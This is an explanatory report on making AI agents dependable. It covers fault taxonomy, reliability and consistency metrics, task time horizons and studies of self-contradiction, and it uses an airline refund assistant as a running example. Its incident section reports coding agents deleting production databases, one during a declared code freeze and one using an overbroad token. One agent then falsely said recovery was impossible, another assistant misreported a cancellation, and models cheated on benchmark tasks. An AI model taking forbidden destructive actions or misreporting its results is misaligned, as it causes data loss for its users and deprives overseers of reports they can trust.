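# Making AI systems dependable: engineering methods and their limits

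## What it means for an AI system to be dependable

A system is dependable if its users can justifiably trust the service it provides. Engineers developed this idea for conventional computers, and a joint committee of two professional bodies began to settle its vocabulary in 1980. The idea now also applies to machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These systems, especially language models, often do difficult work well, but they also fail on requests that look easy, contradict themselves, and give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. Anyone who wants to let such a system pay out money or change records has to turn a component that usually works into a service that people can justifiably trust.

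### Dependability, reliability, robustness and coherence

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives two definitions of dependability. The older one is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". This requires evidence, so a system that never fails does not meet the definition if nobody knows anything about it. The second definition provides a test, which is whether the system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Every real system fails sometimes, so somebody has to decide beforehand how often and how badly it may fail.

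Dependability covers several attributes. Availability means that the system is ready to provide correct service, and safety means that it has no catastrophic consequences for users or the environment. Integrity means that nothing alters the system improperly, and maintainability means that people can repair and modify it. These attributes can conflict. For example, an assistant that refused every refund request would never pay the wrong person, but it would be useless to customers who were owed refunds.

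Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service. Here it means how consistently a system does its task correctly over repeated use and under ordinary variation in conditions. This definition suits language models, which may answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next even though no part has broken. A reliable system can still be unsafe, because even a very rare failure may be disastrous.

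Robustness is narrower than dependability: it means maintaining performance when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident (a customer's typing errors) or by attack (a message written to trick the system into making a payment).

The 2004 taxonomy does not include coherence, which is a system's agreement with itself across repeated runs, across logically related answers, and over the course of a long task. Coherence is practical to check because an observer can detect incoherence without knowing the right answer. If an assistant tells one customer that a fare is refundable and another that the same fare is not, at least one reply is wrong. But coherence does not show that a system's answers are right, since it can repeat the same mistake every time.

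### From fault to failure

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A *failure* is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error.

Suppose an airline changes its refund policy but nobody updates the copy its assistant consults. The outdated paragraph is a fault, which stays dormant until a customer makes a request it applies to. A wrong deadline then enters the assistant's working text, which is an error. The error spreads when a later step uses the deadline to calculate an amount. The failure occurs only when the airline pays the wrong amount, so a check before payment could still prevent it. For the accounting system that receives it, the wrong payment is an external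 fault that can start the same chain there.

A learned system's failure may be *unsignalled*, meaning that the user gets no warning of it, as with a fluent false answer. The fault may also lie in the *specification*, the precise statement of what the system must and must not do. If its writers misdescribed the job, a service can follow the specification exactly and still fail its users.

The taxonomy groups the remedies into four means:

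- Fault prevention keeps faults from getting into the system in the first place, for instance through better development methods.
- Fault tolerance avoids failures although faults are present, by detecting errors and recovering from them, or by doing the same computation through several channels.
- Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults.
- Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how many will arise, and what they are likely to cause.

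Fault prevention and fault tolerance make a system able to deliver trustworthy service. Fault removal and fault forecasting give people reason to believe that it does, which is what "justifiably" refers to in the definition. Tolerance depends on redundant channels failing independently, an assumption that engineers can easily get wrong. Avižienis and colleagues observe that channels of identical design can cope with elusive faults, which nobody can reproduce at will. The channels need separate designs to cope with a fault that the same input triggers every time.

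### How a language model and an agent work

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each token, a word or fragment of a word, that could come next in a text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters, often many billions of them, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next in a vast body of text. Further training makes the model more likely to produce replies that people or automatic graders rate well.

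To write a reply, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

A language model draws one token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the lengthened text. The temperature, T, controls how evenly the probability is spread across the possible tokens. Suppose the text so far is "Your fare is" and the possible continuations are "non-refundable", "refundable" and "transferable", treated for simplicity as single tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and just under 2%. So at T = 1, roughly one in four customers with a non-refundable fare would read that it is refundable, and the rest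 of the reply would build on that word because it has become part of the input.

Lowering the temperature makes the replies more uniform, but it does not make the most likely token true. The model may produce the same hallucination, a plausible but false statement, every time. A lower temperature also does not guarantee repeatability. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) reviews experiments in which prompts that should have produced one fixed output gave markedly different ones from run to run.

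An agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps. The developer gives the model a list of operations, such as "look up booking" or "issue payment", and a format for requesting them. When the model generates text in that format, an ordinary program carries out the operation and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model produces a final reply or the program stops it.

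When a model can use tools, a wrong token can move money. Tool use also creates new kinds of failure. Vinay lists calls to tools that do not exist, calls with invalid arguments, and plans that repeat a step without ever finishing. A less obvious problem is that the action and the sentence reporting it are separate outputs, and nothing in the loop forces them to agree.

### Why ordinary software engineering does not carry over

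In conventional refund software, the rule that customers must apply within 90 days is a line of code that a programmer can read. A tester can try days 89, 90 and 91 and be fairly confident about day 200, because the same branch of the program handles every late application. If the rule is wrong, someone corrects the line and reruns the old tests.

A language model has no such line of code. Its developers choose the examples and the training procedure, and its behaviour results from the training. An airline can write the 90-day rule into the model's instructions, but these are more input text, so they change the probabilities of different answers without guaranteeing that the model follows the rule. An engineer can print the model's parameters but cannot identify a section of them that is the refund rule. The cause of an error therefore often remains "hypothesized", in the taxonomy's terms,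 and the repair (a reworded instruction or more training) may change answers that used to be right.

Testing is weakened most. The tester could be confident about day 200 because they knew that the program treats all late applications alike. With a learned model, a success on one late application is only statistical evidence about the next. Vinay describes how behaviour can change markedly when the phrasing, format or order of an input changes slightly but its meaning stays the same. Evaluators of earlier machine-learning systems, such as image classifiers, could at least assume a fixed mapping from input to output, but this assumption fails when a model samples its replies.

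The older discipline's fault–error–failure chain and four means apply unchanged. Most of an agent is also ordinary software. Its tools, its permissions and the database behind them all have specifications and code that people can read. Only the learned component, where the decisions happen, lacks these.

### Three failures in use

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) decided the case for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that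 a customer had no reason to know which part of the website to believe. He called the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "remarkable" and rejected it. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The airline disclosed nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the case is weak evidence about language models in particular, but it is a clear example of a company being held liable for a service that contradicted itself.

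In the second case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a software-development platform. Fortune (2025), drawing on his posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to rule out any change. The agent then stated that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand. The agent had both taken a forbidden action and misreported its consequences, and the false report could have made the loss permanent. The agent also apologized and attributed the deletion to panic, but a model generates such an explanation in the same way as any other text, so it is weak evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development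 and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Something similar happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was trying to fix a credential mismatch when it deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's later account, which Jacobs quoted in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. According to that account, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment.

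In Railway's own version of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent called ran them immediately, with no undo. Early reports treated months of data as lost, but Railway then recovered it, as Crane confirmed on 27 April in a post reproduced by Tom's Hardware. Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

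Railway and Crane each had an interest in where the blame fell, but their accounts agree on how the failure happened. The error was a wrong assumption in the model's working text, and it became a failure because a token granted too much access and the deletion had no undo. Replit and Railway both responded by changing the ordinary software around the model, which they could specify and inspect.

### The running example: an airline's refund assistant

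This report uses one example throughout to compare methods, an agent that handles refund requests for an airline. Airlines have begun to deploy similar agents. In August 2026 Colleen McCarthy asked Delta Air Lines' assistant to cancel the outbound half of a round trip and keep the flight home. According to View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe*, the assistant confirmed that the return was still booked, but the refund record she posted covered both flights. This is one passenger's account. The blog conjectures that the assistant described what she wanted without checking what the ticketing system had done. It adds that human agents make the same kind of mistake, but one reservation at a time, while a defective automated process can repeat it thousands of times.

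All the numbers in the example are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic. The assistant handles 1,000 requests a day. Each request takes ten steps: read the message, identify the customer, find the booking, determine the fare type, find the rule that applies, check the dates, look for earlier refunds, calculate the amount, issue the payment, and write the confirmation. Each step uses the results of those before it, so one wrong step spoils the request. Every step is right 99% of the time. The airline will tolerate at most one wrong payment in 10,000 requests, which is one every ten days.

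If errors at different steps are statistically independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is

0.99^10 ≈ 0.904.

At about 1,000 requests a day, a 90.4% success rate means about 96 failures. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, made the same point on a larger scale in a speech reported by Goldstuck in *AWS re:Invent*: an agent that is right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of making 1,000 independent decisions without a mistake.

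The result does not depend heavily on the errors being independent. If no two errors fell on the same request, 100 requests a day would fail, but the number would drop to 10 if the errors always fell on the same requests because a few difficult ones caused every step to fail.

Some failed requests don't result in a wrong payment, but deny a customer money that the airline owes or garble the confirmation of a correct refund. But even if only one failure in ten sent out a wrong sum, the airline would make about 96 wrong payments per 10,000 requests, against a target of one. Improving the model alone would get all ten steps right in 9,999 requests out of 10,000 only if each step were right about 99.999% of the time, which would require cutting the error rate per step by a factor of a thousand.

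## Setting a target and measuring reliability

The airline will accept at most one wrong payment in 10,000 requests. That target is usable because it specifies the failure, the requests it covers and the acceptable rate. An organisation may need several such targets, since some failures do far more damage than others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that aviation regulators sort failures by severity and attach a probability to each class. For the worst class, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The airline could similarly tolerate a garbled confirmation much more often than a wrong payment.

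Most published tests of agents report average accuracy, which is the share of tasks the agent solved, usually in a single run. This does not show whether the agent would solve the same tasks again, whether it could handle a reworded request, or how much damage its failures do. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore propose twelve further measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "reliability" to cover all four, a broader meaning than consistent success over repeated use.

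### Consistency

To measure consistency, an evaluator gives the agent each of T tasks several times under the same conditions. If p(t) is the share of runs on task t that succeed, the outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p(t) − 1)², with the sum running over all tasks.

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds exactly half the time.

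Suppose two agents each average 80% on 100 test requests. The steady agent always solves the same 80 and always fails the other 20, so its outcome consistency is 1. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each request, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The chance of solving a randomly chosen request five times in a row is 80% for the steady agent and 0.8^5, or about 33%, for the erratic one.

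Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Researchers more often report pass@k, the chance that at least one does, which reverses the ranking. With five attempts, the steady agent still scores 80%, but the erratic one scores 99.97%. Pass@k suits work in which someone can pick out the good attempt, such as a program that can be checked with tests, but it is the wrong measure for an airline that pays out on the first attempt.

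The steady agent is easier to manage. Once the airline has found the 20 requests the agent gets wrong, staff can handle requests of that kind. Until then, every customer who makes such a request gets a wrong result. The two agents also need different fixes, since repeating a task only helps with errors that vary between runs. Outcome consistency has to be reported alongside accuracy, because an agent that failed every task every time would have a perfect consistency score of 1.

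A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs per request, the erratic agent will succeed all five times on about a third of the requests by luck, and those requests will look perfectly consistent. Its expected score is about 0.49 instead of the true 0.36.

Rabanser and colleagues also compare the steps an agent takes to reach its result. One measure compares how often each type of action occurred in two runs of the same task. Another compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one. Suppose the refund assistant finds the booking, checks the rule, looks for earlier refunds and pays in one run, and swaps the two middle steps in another. The runs score 1 on the first measure because the types of action match completely. They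 score 0.5 on the second because turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in four places. This difference would matter to an auditor who has to reconstruct how a payment came about, though the same variation may be welcome in creative work.

The last consistency measure is how much resource use varies between runs. For each resource, such as money or time, the evaluator divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean, then averages these ratios and takes exp(−average). If the average ratio is 0.5, the score is about 0.61.

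### Robustness, predictability and safety

The three robustness measures share one formula:

R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions, 1).

The changed conditions can be faults, such as a tool that times out; harmless changes in the environment, such as a database that returns its fields in a new order; or paraphrases of the instructions. An agent that solves 90% of requests as first written and 81% of the same requests reworded has a prompt robustness of 0.9. Because the ratio compares averages, an agent that fails ten tasks it had solved before the rewording, and solves ten it had failed, would still score 1, even though the wording changed the result on twenty tasks. An evaluator should therefore look at the individual tasks as well.

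Predictability concerns whether the agent's stated confidence helps anyone foresee its failures. The evaluator asks for a confidence between 0 and 1 on each task and sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence. Calibration is then

P = 1 − Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where n(b) is the number of tasks in the bin and N is the total. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence:

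D = (pairs in which the success had the higher confidence) / (successes × failures).

Calibration alone is not enough to decide which requests need a human check. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the airline can't use its confidence to identify the 20% of requests it gets wrong. Suppose another agent, also right 80% of the time, reports 95% on every success and 30% on every failure. Its calibration is only 0.90, since 95% should have been 100% and 30% should have been zero. But its discrimination is perfect, and the airline could catch every failure by sending all requests with confidence below 60% to staff. The Brier score combines both properties. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The first agent scores 0.84 and the second scores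 0.98.

For safety, which here means only limited damage in operation, the evaluator writes down constraints, such as "verify the customer's identity" and "refund the correct amount". Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Each violating task gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its worst violation, and the harm score is 1 minus the average severity of those tasks. Together they give

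S = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score),

which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity.

An agent that commits a minor violation on one request in 20 has the same safety score, 0.9875, as an agent that commits a grave violation on one request in 80. Rabanser and colleagues worry that averages can hide rare disasters in this way, so they leave safety out of their overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit. If the airline counted each wrong payment as grave and no other violations occurred, its target would correspond to a safety score of 0.9999.

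### What fifteen models achieved

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. An earlier preprint covered 14 models and misstated the calculation of outcome consistency, so consistency figures quoted from it may differ from these results.

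The agents worked on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. The second has 26 tasks from τ-bench (tau-bench) and is close to the refund assistant's work. The agent talks to a simulated airline customer, consults a database, and issues refunds or changes bookings.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The evaluators set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, so that any variation between runs would come from sources other than random sampling. One such source is rounding, because computers can get slightly different sums when they add the same numbers in a different order, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The evaluators also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, injected faults with a probability of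 20%, and changed the names and data formats that the tools used. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and they used a language model to check the records of the runs for violations.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The paper suggests that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, but it does not rule out other causes, such as task difficulty.

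Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents often failed when repeating a task they had already solved. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes them vary more from run to run.

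Most models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but paraphrased instructions still caused many of them trouble. This is odd, since a time-out seems more disruptive than a change of wording. The reason may partly be that the tests were mild. Most models scored near the maximum on faults and formats, and by the paper's own account the changes covered only part of what agents meet in practice. The trouble with paraphrasing still matters, because a business such as an airline cannot control how its customers word their requests.

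Calibration improved clearly in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The evaluators asked the agent how confident it was only after it had finished, so they did not test whether it could recognise a doubtful case before acting, as a refund assistant would have to do before it paid.

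Recent models broke fewer constraints, and most violations were low or moderate in severity. On τ-bench, the most common violation in all models was a wrong charge or refund, the failure that the airline's target forbids.

The study's limitations affect how far an airline could rely on it. It used two sets of tasks and a single scaffold (the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools) for each, and other scaffolds might give different results. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. The choice and weighting of the measures are partly subjective, although Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, that they fixed the list of measures before running the experiments. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy.

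A more basic objection is that separate measures of reliability are unnecessary if accuracy gets high enough, since an agent that is always right is also consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but consider current agents far from it. In their post, they put the accuracy needed for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999%, a range that includes the airline's 99.99%. Whether growing capability will get agents to that level is disputed.

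### How errors accumulate over long tasks

The refund assistant gets each of its ten steps right 99% of the time, but it gets the whole request right only about 90% of the time. Longer tasks give a system more chances to fail, and the best-known measurements of this come from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks the model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

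Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure and reanalyse the data. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, which a program can mark automatically. Software engineers attempted each task, typically about four times in all, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. It then ran each model repeatedly on the tasks and fitted a curve for the probability of success p on a task of length t:

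ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The constant α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how steeply success falls with length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler account. Suppose that a task consists of many small parts, that failing any part fails the task, and that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human working time. Success then declines like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

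p = 0.5^(t/H),

where H, the half-life, is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The length at which a model reaches any other success rate p is H × ln p / ln 0.5, which gives 0.32 of H for 80% and about a seventieth of H for 99%.

Ord found that this curve, which has one adjustable constant, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's curve, which has two. He presented the fit as suggestive, since he had made no formal comparison and did not know whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of tasks. The figures that METR has published for three of Anthropic's models all fall below his ratio of 0.32:

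| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 06 min | at least 16 h | at most 0.19 |

Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet within the margin of error. If Opus 4.5 failed at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half, more than three times METR's figure.

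In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A colleague's reanalysis had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

p = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, with most near 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. A k of 0.6 implies an 80% horizon about 0.15 times as long as the 50% horizon. Mythos Preview would fit this ratio if its 50% horizon were about 20 hours, but the ratio for Opus 4.5 is still lower, which puzzled Ord.

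An agent's failure rate can fall without the agent becoming more careful or better at correcting itself as it works. Ord had already noted in 2025 that tasks may differ in difficulty per minute. Agents fail the harder tasks early, so the long tasks they complete are disproportionately easy. The failure rate across the whole set would then fall even if it were constant within every task.

The ratios in the table are also weaker evidence than they appear. As METR (2026) acknowledged in January, its 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-constant curve, so they are not independent measurements. The ratio depends only on the curve's slope, β. If a model unexpectedly succeeds on some very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even though it has done no worse on short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all models predicted held-out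 results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. With a common slope, every model would have the same ratio, so some of the differences in the table may be noise.

This makes it hard to estimate from METR's figures how long a task a model can complete at the success rates an airline needs. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the constant-rate formula gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, and the Weibull formula with k = 0.6 gives under one minute. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that nobody really knows how long a task these models can do with 99% reliability. The airline's target of 99.99% is even further from anything METR has measured.

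Human working time may also be a poor guide to how hard a short task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than those that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same held for refunds, the airline could not assume that a five-minute request was much safer than a half-hour one.

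### Errors that cluster at a few decisions

Both Ord's formula and the ten-step calculation treat errors as something that accrues along the way. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that this is the wrong picture of how language models write. Most tokens follow almost automatically from the words around them. Only about 5% to 10%, in the studies that they review, depend on distant context, and a mistake at one of these *key tokens* sends the rest of the text down a wrong path that still reads fluently. If a text has n tokens and k of them are key, then

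P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where e_key is the error rate at key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate at the others. If k grows more slowly than n, long texts are much safer than a uniform error rate would suggest.

To apply the same idea to the refund assistant, we can suppose that only two of its ten steps, determining the fare type and finding the rule, ever go wrong, each 5% of the time. The assistant then gets 0.95², or 90.25%, of requests right, almost the same as the 90.4% for ten steps with errors of 1% each. If the airline adds ten routine steps, success falls to about 82% when errors are spread evenly but stays at 90.25% when they occur only at the two decisions. A second check on those two decisions would also deal with every failure, whereas evenly spread errors would require a check on every step.

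Arbuzov and colleagues describe their argument as a synthesis of other people's results. Nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one set of tasks, and the slow growth of k is a hypothesis. Their evidence is about tokens, and they leave the connection to an agent's steps for future work. An airline can find out where its assistant's errors occur by recording each step and marking it separately.

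### When the yardstick is wrong

An evaluation can contain mistakes. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They found that every model was more accurate on these tasks than on the full set. Among the reliability measures, predictability improved the most, while consistency and robustness showed no dependable gain.

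In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers asked the US standards agency to warn evaluators that errors in an answer key can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Repeated runs do not expose the error, because an agent that gives the right answer every time will consistently appear to fail.

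METR's horizons depend on similar choices. Its 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes lengthens the horizon, even though a user would get no legitimate work from them. Task selection has a smaller but still considerable effect. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimates for the same models changed, rising by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5 and falling by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4.

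Long tasks are expensive to produce, so a test may include only a handful, and those can decide the result. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on an internet forum, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time. Many of the longer ones came from cybersecurity contests, and the critique argued that a company could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests.

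METR's newest measurements, published in November, are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker on judgment than on coding. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

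A horizon measured on tasks that a program can grade may therefore overstate what a model can do in messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from the same month, argues this from OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. It interprets the data as showing that the length of task OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

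Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan advise organisations to build evaluations around their own work. The airline could take past refund requests, have staff create an answer key with the right result for each, and run the assistant on them repeatedly, with reworded messages and failing tools. It would have to score the payment actually sent, not the assistant's description of it. If staff made mistakes on 1% of 10,000 test requests, the answer key would contain 100 errors, while the target allows only one wrong payment. Someone would have to recheck every case in which the assistant and the key disagreed, and also a sample of those in which they agreed, because a clerk and a language model can misread the same rule in the same way.

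## Telling random errors from systematic ones

The refund assistant fails on about 96 of its 1,000 daily requests. The right fix for a failure depends on what happens when the assistant retries the same request. If the assistant usually succeeds, the error was random, and the airline can remove it by running the request several times and combining the answers. If the assistant fails in the same way every time, the error is systematic. Retrying then only repeats the wrong answer, and someone has to find the cause, such as an outdated rule or a misleading instruction.

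Engineers can tell the two apart by copying the failed requests into a test environment, where no money moves, and running each one 20 times. A request that fails on 3 of the 20 runs has a random error. One that fails on all 20 almost certainly has a systematic error, since a request that failed half the time would fail 20 times in a row only about once in a million. Cases in between are harder to handle. If a request fails on 14 runs with the same wrong amount each time, the results vary, but choosing the most common answer would return the wrong amount every time.

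### Three senses of coherence

The outcome consistency score measures whether an assistant's results agree when the same request is run several times. An assistant can score well and still contradict itself in other ways.

An evaluator can test a model's coherence by asking it separate questions whose answers constrain one another. Two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. "Is this fare refundable?" and "Is this fare non-refundable?" should get opposite answers, and the probabilities the model gives to "yes" for each should add up to one.

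An assistant is coherent over a long task if its later steps agree with its earlier ones. If the developers record each step, a program can check that the fare type the assistant found in step four is the one it used to calculate the amount in step eight, and that the confirmation matches the payment actually sent. According to the passenger, Delta's assistant failed the second check, because it confirmed a flight home that the refund record showed as cancelled.

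### Contradictions under rewording and negation

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 older models on factual and mathematical questions, each asked in several wordings. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those whose meaning had shifted. Decoding was deterministic, so the differences came from the wording and not from sampling. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, because gains and losses largely cancelled out. But in the worst cases, over 23% of questions got a different grade in their original wording than in most of the wordings, and 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results.

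In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) changed the logical form instead. Each of their 350 families has a basic question and four reformulations, such as a double negation or a contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the basic questions right, but it got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. With independent errors at the basic question's rate, it would have got all five right in about 95% of families, so having five chances to fail does not explain the gap. Contrapositives added the most errors, while rewriting a question in the passive voice added almost none.

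Letting the models reason for longer raised GPT-5.4-mini to 85.4% but left the larger GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved greatly on nested negations, but on questions about "all" and "some" it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250. This one-sided pattern suggests a systematic error.

Plain rewording did much less harm in Gu and Chen's study than in the study by Faghih and colleagues, but the models and questions also differed. Gu and Chen used short, template-based logic problems that the models nearly always solved in their basic form, whereas a model may have only partly learned an obscure fact.

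Models also make errors with negation outside logic problems. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a "not" into questions that a model had answered correctly. Any city except Madrid would be a valid reply to "What is not the capital of Spain?", yet the eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The six open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

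Yoon and colleagues found an explanation by changing signals inside four of the open networks. The "not" weakens the original answer and strengthens a favourite alternative, but if the original answer has strong enough support, the model still gives it. Sampling again is therefore unlikely to help where the model is most confident. A refund assistant could have this problem with an ordinary question such as "Which of my two tickets is not refundable?"

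Numerical answers can contradict each other too. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) asked three small models for the probability of a claim and, separately, of its opposite. The two answers should add up to one, but one model's added up to 1.18 on average. All three models failed the test, and the mismatch persisted under repeated sampling. A simple repair is to average each answer with one minus the other. If a model gives "refundable" 0.70 and "non-refundable" 0.48, the repaired values are (0.70 + 0.52)/2 = 0.61 and 0.39. These add up to one, but they need not be accurate. A model that always answered 0.5 would also pass the test, though its answers would be uninformative. When Imel and Qi fed the repaired values into further rounds of questions, the final results beat the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models.

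Sometimes the contradiction comes from the test, because a paraphrase changes the meaning of the question. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a model asked to paraphrase "What nationality was Person X?" instead asked about the person's ethnic background, which can have a different answer. Accuracy on one set of questions fell from 37.0% to 27.4% when the paraphrasing model was given only the question, but only to 36.4% when it was also given the right answer and could preserve it.

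### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Its larger question was whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, like a "hot mess". It relies on a standard result in statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

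Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate the two by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied the random sampling and, in the multiple-choice tests, the example questions in the prompt. If the model gives a probability for each option, one version of the split is

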